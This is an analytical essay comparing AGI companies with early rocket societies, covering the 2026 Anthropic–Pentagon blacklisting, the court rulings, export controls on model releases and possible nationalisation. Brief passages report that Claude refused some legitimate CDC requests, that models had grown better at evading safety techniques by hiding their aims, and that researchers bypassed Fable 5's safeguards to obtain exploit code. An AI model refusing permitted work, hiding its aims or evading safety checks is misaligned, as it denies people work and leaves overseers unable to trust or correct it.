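On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promises about weapons and surveillance. Hassabis, by then the head of Google's AI work, announced the change with another executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security. About 200 DeepMind employees had already signed a letter in May 2024 asking Google to end its military contracts. The protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, and Google did not give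 way.

The companies gave similar reasons, mostly about competition from China. They also had commercial reasons, since each could see its rivals selling to the same customer. Both reasons were weaker for Google in 2018.

### Contracts, revenue and commissions

In June 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million. In July it made awards of the same maximum size to Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Anthropic's agreement was to run for two years, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the US District Court for the Northern District of California decided part of the company's later dispute. The military had also given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after vetting it for 18 months.

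None of the companies seems to publish its military revenue, but these limits allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's contract was due to last about a year, when the company's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year, so the contract could have supplied about 2 per cent of it. Anthropic could have earned an average of $100 million a year from its award, also about 2 per cent of its revenue, which had reached a rate of just over $5 billion a year by August 2025. The true shares could be higher, because the armed forces also buy AI through contractors such as Palantir, or lower, because $200 million was a maximum.

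On 13 June 2025, three days before the Pentagon announced OpenAI's contract, the Army Reserve commissioned four current and former technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to advise the Army part-time. They were Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer; Bob McGrew, who had left OpenAI the year before; and Andrew Bosworth and Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir. Unlike von Braun in 1932, Weil could work for the military without leaving his civilian organisation.

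### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, where the military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. (The Defense Department has called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) But Anthropic's terms had always forbidden using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI itself selects and attacks targets.

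In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. In a new AI strategy on 9 January 2026, the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, Defense One (2026) reported.

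Amodei gave a different reason for each exception. He thought that fully autonomous weapons might one day be necessary but that current AI was too unreliable for them, and he offered to help the Pentagon improve it. He objected to mass surveillance partly on principle. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. A promise to obey the law would not prevent this, because it is already legal.

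Hegseth's officials objected to a supplier having any say over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. An Anthropic executive had apparently also questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

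The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes the best general argument for the government, which is that officials who answer to the president and the public should decide how to fight, and that a supplier who can withhold a critical technology or set conditions on it creates a risk even without intending sabotage. This is a good reason to avoid depending on such a supplier. It is less clear that the argument justifies barring an unrelated business from using Claude just because that business also sells something to the Army.

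### The blacklisting

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said other suppliers had never raised them, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an enemy might sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

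Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump used his own social network to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. In an internal memo that leaked, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He apologised for the memo in a statement Anthropic published in early March.

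The Pentagon's behaviour over the next few weeks did not suggest that it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei draft contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model that was unusually good at finding software flaws, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began using it.

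Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, many times the maximum value of its contract. The government could do this damage because many of Anthropic's private customers also sold to the armed forces.

### Two courts and two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. The courts reached opposite results:

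| Government measure | Effect | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Federal agencies must stop using Anthropic's products | San Francisco judge blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's order of 27 February | Military contractors may do no business with Anthropic | San Francisco judge blocked it in August |
| Designation under a defence procurement law | Anthropic may not supply the military's national security systems | San Francisco judge struck it down in August |
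| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its procurement | Washington appeals court upheld it in September |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. The government's whole case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. Once the military had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it, shut it down or see what the military asked it to do. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company.

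The appeals court in Washington was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of managing military purchases during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May.

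On 25 September the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the designation was reasonable, because "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim that Lin had accepted a month earlier.

Katsas's worry is hard to reconcile with the evidence in San Francisco if he meant that Anthropic might switch Claude off. It makes more sense if he meant that the model might refuse an instruction on its own, as a commercial version of Claude did in 2025 with some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix that problem, and it supplied the military with a different version. The risk of refusals is real, but the Pentagon could check for them by testing each model before using it, as it already did.

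Employees of OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, acting in a personal capacity. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in its support. The OpenAI and Google employees were defending a competitor's right to refuse, whereas Google's staff had protested against their own employer in 2018.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are few to base a forecast on.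 The request was still pending in late November. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its own purchases, but Lin's ruling stops it from banning its contractors from using Claude in unrelated work.

### Government control over model releases

The US government also gained influence over when companies could release their models, whether or not they sold to the military. Mythos prompted much of this, because a model that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary arrangement with these main steps:

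- The government measures a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, using classified tests.
- The director of the NSA decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model".
- The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The government and the developer choose those partners together.

A military agency therefore decides which models the arrangement covers. But the order ruled out using it to create a compulsory licence for new models.

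Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used an existing compulsory power, export controls, on two versions of a new model that Anthropic had released on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, with strong safeguards, was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, was for a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either version, even inside the United States. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, notes that this included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationalities, so it withdrew both versions from everyone.

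Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and reported that they could do the same. It had a strong interest in that result, but it named the models so others could check. It then trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for testing them.

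On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners because officials had asked it to, though they had not ordered it to. Altman called the delay "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration approved a general release on 8 July. The think tank argues that such approvals amount to licensing, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. It persistently criticises Trump, but accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way.

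The government has shown that it can take a model off the market within days, and companies now have good reason to ask before releasing one. Nobody knows what would happen if a developer refused a request under the June order. Officials reportedly finished the arrangement in early August but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share their models with other governments.

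### Chinese companies' models

The Chinese armed forces can use many Chinese models without negotiating terms. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI publish the weights of leading models, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with enough computers can run these models. In February 2025 Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, showed a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's technology. Journalists have since found Chinese military research papers and purchasing notices that mention DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. These documents are good evidence of what the armed forces want, but weaker evidence of what they already use. In 2025 an American official claimed, without publishing proof, that DeepSeek was willingly helping the Chinese military.

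A company that publishes its models' weights cannot easily stop an army from using them. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military adapted Meta's Llama model, although Meta's terms then banned military use. Anthropic keeps its commercial models on its own and its partners' computers, so it has more control over who uses them. Amodei wrote that Anthropic gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, some of which the Pentagon had listed as military companies.

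The American measures on model release do not cover these Chinese models either. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the administration left open models out of its framework, which depends on developers' cooperation. The administration can therefore ask OpenAI to delay a release, but it has no similar arrangement for Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi K3.

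## Where the comparison with AGI developers holds and where it fails

AGI developers resemble the rocket societies most closely in two ways. Their technology is useful to both civilians and armies, and some of their leaders believe that working with the military now will help them reach a larger goal. The two differ most in funding. The VfR had lost most of its members and its best patron by the time the Army hired von Braun, whereas the American AGI companies get far more money from investors and customers than from the armed forces.

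On the seven conditions for absorption, the American companies compare with the VfR like this:

| Condition | VfR | American AGI developers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Costs beyond private means | Yes | No, so far |
| No other large customer | Yes | No |
| Shared hardware | Yes, for a long-range missile | Yes, more fully than with rockets |
| Officers able to judge | Yes | Partly |
| Engineers hired singly | Yes | Possible, but of limited use to an army |
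| State able to close outside work | Yes, under the Nazis | Partly, and only at home |
| Military work as a stage | Von Braun yes; others divided | Several leaders yes; staff divided |

### Private money and civilian customers

In 1930 the German Army's rocket budget was 35 times what the VfR's most generous patron gave in a year. In AI, by contrast, private companies spend far more than the military. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own many of the data centres that AGI developers use, expect to spend $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. That is nearly three times what they spent two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

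The Trump administration asked for about $1.01 trillion for national defence in 2026, up from roughly $890 billion in 2025. Four companies are investing nearly three-quarters of the 2026 request. The request included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, less than a fiftieth of what the companies are investing. Neither figure measures AGI research exactly, because the companies also build ordinary cloud services and the Pentagon buys AI under other headings, but the gap is too large to be explained by these differences.

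Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. Its revenue in the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic had 11,900 business customers worth more than $100,000 a year each, up from 950 in September 2025. Computing and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in those six months (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*), or 55 per cent of revenue. OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year in October, according to *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026).

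Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, according to a Bloomberg figure that *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites. At that rate, the company takes in $200 million, the most its two-year Pentagon contract could have paid, in little more than a day. The contract could have supplied about 2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in August 2025 and about 0.15 per cent a year later.

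The companies have also taken on large financial obligations. Tully counts seven contracts under which Anthropic will pay $630 billion for computing, $441 billion of which it cannot cancel. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $800 billion. Private companies can still fund AGI development, but they are betting that their sales will keep growing.

The founders have kept more control than their dependence on investors might suggest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that most holders of the company's non-voting shares are strategic business partners, who have invested without getting a vote. Nebel wanted roughly this arrangement with the Army, but Becker refused.

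### One system for civilians and soldiers

A missile and a satellite launcher can share a motor, but the best design for one is often wrong for the other. The Red Army's most useful rocket contributed almost nothing to spaceflight, and nitric acid was a better oxidizer for military rockets than for rockets meant to reach orbit. An AI model needs much less adaptation between civilian and hostile uses, since the same model can find software flaws for a hospital or for an attacker.

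The American rocket cases suggest that a group is safe from absorption only while the military has no use for what it makes. AGI developers no longer have that protection. But because armies can use the same models as other customers, they have less reason to build their own. Becker had to fund the development of a long-range rocket because nobody was selling one, while the Pentagon can buy models that companies have already developed for other customers.

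Some military work still needs special development. A drone may have to run a small model on its own computer without a network connection, and an intelligence agency may want to train a model on secret data. A defence contractor can often do this work without the original developer's help.

### Judging the work and hiring the engineers

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025), a former Pentagon official, says the US government understands AGI poorly. He thinks many people in Washington are unaware that it could arrive soon, or do not believe it. He blames this poor understanding partly on AI researchers who used to think that discussing AGI with Washington would make it more dangerous.

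The armed forces can manage without their own Dornberger, though. They can borrow expertise, as the Air Corps did from the National Academy of Sciences, and try out a model on their own tasks before buying it. Dornberger could not try out a rocket that had never flown. Judging whether a model will behave well in unfamiliar situations is much harder, even for its developer. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims. Anthropic added that its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline as a result".

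Hiring researchers one at a time would not give an army what the German army got from von Braun. He could continue his work at the army's test stand, but a researcher who left Anthropic for the Pentagon would need the kind of data centre that only a few companies own. Those companies also pay more than any army could. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million. Beall wants technologists to join the government "in positions of authority", but mainly so that it can make better decisions about AI.

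### What the state could close or take

The US government has already shown that it can force a company to withdraw a model, and it might also be able to seize the company itself. Porcaro (2026) explains in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the Constitution allows the government to take almost any private property, including patents and shares, if it pays "just compensation". In his simplest example, the government pays $200 million for a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than a year's defence budget, but Porcaro thinks the government might get control for far less.

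Officials might try to take control of Anthropic by seizing only two kinds of share. One class lets an independent trust elect most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. Neither gives its holder any right to money, so officials might argue that both are almost worthless. A court could reasonably reply that control of such a valuable company is worth a great deal.

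A president would also need authority from Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from taking over the country's steel mills, although he said he needed them for the Korean War.

These powers apply only within a country's borders. The Nazi government could close private rocketry in Germany without worrying much about foreign amateurs, who were no further ahead than the German ones. If the American government closed its own AGI companies, the Chinese ones would keep running. This makes a general ban less attractive to officials, but it also gives them a reason to control the American companies more closely.

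### The belief that a compromise serves the larger goal

Von Braun said he worked for the Army because it could pay for the rockets he wanted to build. The leaders of AGI companies argue that democracies must lead in AI, and that working with their armed forces helps them do so. In both cases, people with a grand aim accept a customer whose purposes differ from their own, expecting the result to be worth it.

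AGI developers do not need the military's money. If Anthropic never sold anything to the Pentagon again, it would lose a tiny share of its revenue. It therefore has to justify military work by arguing about who gets powerful AI first, and it can turn down a particular contract without giving up its main aim. Von Braun, by contrast, could not have left the Army in 1935 and kept building large rockets in Germany.

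The AGI developers made their biggest compromise with investors, as OpenAI did in 2019. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a plan to have AI do more and more of the company's AI research. Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and he concludes that it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. A company can believe that AGI is dangerous and still race to build it because it thinks a less careful rival would otherwise win. Rocket enthusiasts could reason the same way about a foreign missile programme, but most had joined a society simply because they liked rockets.

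Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such a belief is sincere or just convenient. Von Braun's arrest is some evidence that he meant it, as is Anthropic's costly refusal to drop its last two restrictions. The refusal shows that the company had limits, but it is little help in judging whether the rest of its military work helps to make AI safer.

### Bargaining and going to court

Refusing Becker's terms left Nebel with a site he could not afford to run. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, went to court and won part of its case. No German court would have protected Nebel in this way after 1933.

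Lawsuits take months, so a company needs income while it waits. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when the Pentagon blacklisted it, and $16.8 billion in the third. The Pentagon therefore could not force Anthropic to agree by cutting off its income. The blacklisting could still have cost Anthropic billions, as the company claims, because revenue might have grown faster without it.

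The legal difference is real but easy to exaggerate. According to Nebel, the Army had to buy his and Riedel's patent, so even a dictatorship's army sometimes had to bargain with an inventor who owned something it needed. A court victory for Anthropic does not force the Pentagon to buy from it. OpenAI agreed within hours to supply the military, so Anthropic's refusal did little to limit what the armed forces could do with AI.

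### How an AI system can serve without its makers

An army that wanted a better rocket in 1932 had to employ rocket engineers, because most of what they knew was not written down and every new design needed months of testing. An army today can install a copy of an AI model on its own computers, and the model's developers can stay in their offices and keep selling it to banks and hospitals.

This removes the main reason the German Army had for moving engineers to Kummersdorf. It also means that a researcher who refuses to join the armed forces has little control over how they use the result. Malina could leave his laboratory when he became unhappy with missile work, but a researcher who leaves an AI company cannot take back a model that the military already has.

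Armies still depend on the developers for the next model. A copy that cannot change is safe from interference, but it soon falls behind. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI within one quarter because its models were less impressive, which suggests how quickly an unchanging copy would become outdated.

Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the appeals court in Washington thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design". An army with that fear could buy from several companies, inspect each new model, or demand a say in how its supplier trains the models. Having that say would bring AI developers closest to the position of the rocket engineers, even if nobody changed employer.

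### Earlier rocket analogies for AI

Nobody seems to have argued at length that AGI developers resemble the rocket societies. Comparisons between AI and rockets are usually about the space race or the difficulty of steering.

In 2018 Yudkowsky published *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, an imaginary conversation in which people want to fly to the Moon but have not worked out how gravity bends a rocket's path. He was arguing that AI researchers lacked the basic theory needed to aim a very powerful system. The physicist Max Tegmark has compared AI to a rocket that needs steering as well as power. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". Beall compares the power stations and data centres that AGI will need with the Apollo programme. None of these comparisons is about who employed the engineers.

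The closest comparison to the rocket societies is *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*, a short post by the pseudonymous writer plex (2024). It begins with the cost of the space race, which took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak. A friend had pointed out to plex that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the Moon requires much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and plex asks how much more enthusiastic the engineers were because they could think of their work as a great scientific endeavour.

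plex then makes the same point about interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Companies can use discoveries in this field to build more powerful models, plex argues, and so bring dangerous systems closer, even though the researchers may think they are making AI safer. plex advises being suspicious of safety work that is also profitable and asking who will use it.

The history supports only part of this. Guidance work did overlap, since the same MIT laboratory designed systems for the Polaris missile and for Apollo. But by the mid-1960s America's main land-based missile burned solid fuel, while the Saturn rockets burned liquid fuel and were far too large to be useful weapons. In a comment on the post, Jackson Wagner adds that satellites helped the military with navigation and spying, but that spacesuits and life support were of little use to it. Apollo is therefore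 a weaker example than Peenemünde, where the army did choose the rocket.

The part about motivation is also doubtful. Most engineers at Peenemünde had no earlier interest in spaceflight and worked hard anyway. A noble story can help recruit people like von Braun, but an army can find plenty of others who like the work or need the pay. For interpretability, plex offers one quotation from a research team that used interpretability methods in designing a faster kind of model. This shows that the problem can occur, but not how often.

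### What would bring the cases closer

A collapse in private funding would remove the largest difference between AGI developers and the rocket societies. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its results for the quarter were nearly 20 per cent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Two months without growth do not amount to a collapse, but the companies have made commitments that assume rapid growth.

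If the $441 billion Anthropic cannot avoid paying falls due evenly over five years, it would owe about $88 billion a year. At the third quarter's pace, its revenue is $67 billion a year. By a rough calculation that ignores wages and all other expenses, its $122 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover the difference for nearly six years, or a little over two if revenue halved.

A failing AGI company would probably turn to a larger company before it turned to the military. Google bought DeepMind when it was small, and cloud companies would want a bankrupt developer's models and staff. The VfR had no larger company to turn to. The government might step in if the cloud companies were in trouble at the same time. It could afford to support one developer at $88 billion, about 9 per cent of the defence budget, but replacing the four large companies' investment would take almost three-quarters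 of that budget.

A war would affect several conditions at once. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war there could cut off the companies' supplies and frighten their investors just as the armed forces wanted more AI. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put military orders first. Beall thinks the race to AGI could itself lead to war, because a country that expected to lose permanently might attack data centres or assassinate researchers. But the German and Soviet armies absorbed their rocket groups in peacetime, so armed forces could absorb AGI developers without a war.

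At least at first, secrecy rules would hurt AGI developers less than they would have hurt the VfR, which depended on publicity. An AI company can keep its methods secret and still charge people to use its models. Companies could tolerate most of what Beall wants, which is to hold the leading companies to security rules like those for defence contractors, limit publication of the weights of powerful models, and end research partnerships with universities linked to the Chinese army.

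If the government classified the most capable models, the companies would lose their best products and the customers who pay for the research. If it also required security clearances, many foreign researchers would have to leave. Those who stayed would work on secret systems for a single customer, as von Braun's team did at Kummersdorf.

### Would a national project drift towards weapons?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take over the final stage of AGI development. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure site by late 2026, 2027 or 2028, and a trillion-dollar computing cluster to be built at record speed. He thought the companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's, so the state would not necessarily own them. That November,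 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI.

In December 2026 the researchers were still working for their companies. Aschenbrenner was closer on the scale of the spending, but private companies have been paying for it. His forecast covers another two years.

The rocket programmes suggest why a national AGI project led by the Defense Department might turn towards weapons. Its managers would have to justify their budget by the project's military value, just as Becker told Dornberger in 1936 that he had to justify his. They would favour cyberattacks, intelligence and autonomous weapons, and want models that rarely refuse an order. Research with no military use would have trouble getting funded, as Dushkin's high-altitude rocket did at RNII. Secrecy would keep out critics. Many researchers would stay, telling themselves that the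 medical and scientific benefits would come later.

One reply is that such a project is not inevitable. Armies depend completely on electricity, steel and computers, yet governments mostly buy these from private industry and keep only the last few steps of weapons production secret. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the government controlled so much of the work. If AI is more like electricity, an army can combine ordinary commercial models with its own secret data and tools, and does not need to own the companies.

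The comparison with electricity describes how the Pentagon buys AI today well, but it may not hold in future. Unlike electricity, a model has weights that a spy could copy, and few countries can make the chips or afford the data centres that the largest models need. A government that thought one model could decide a war would want to guard it much more closely than a power station. It could do much of this through security rules and chip controls, without running the research itself. It might also act too late, after other countries and companies had built similar models.

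Another reply is that a national project need not serve the armed forces. Beall calls nationalisation "unthinkable" but wants the government to prepare for it in case AGI threatens the constitutional order or gives somebody too much power. He imagines a partnership that allies could join. NASA shows that a government can pay for a huge technical project under civilian control, and its Saturn rockets were not weapons. But civilian ownership alone does little to prevent military work. RNII belonged to a civilian ministry and built rocket artillery, and the civilian agency that ran American atomic energy also produced nuclear warheads.

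"Drift" is also a misleading word for what happened to the rocket engineers, because the German Army wanted a weapon from the start, as did the Manhattan Project's sponsors. What a national AGI project would build therefore depends heavily on who sets its goals at the beginning and who can change them later.

The United States already has one government AI project that its founders compared with the Manhattan Project. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission to speed up scientific research with AI. He assigned it to the Energy Department, which runs some of the country's best civilian laboratories and also maintains its nuclear warheads.
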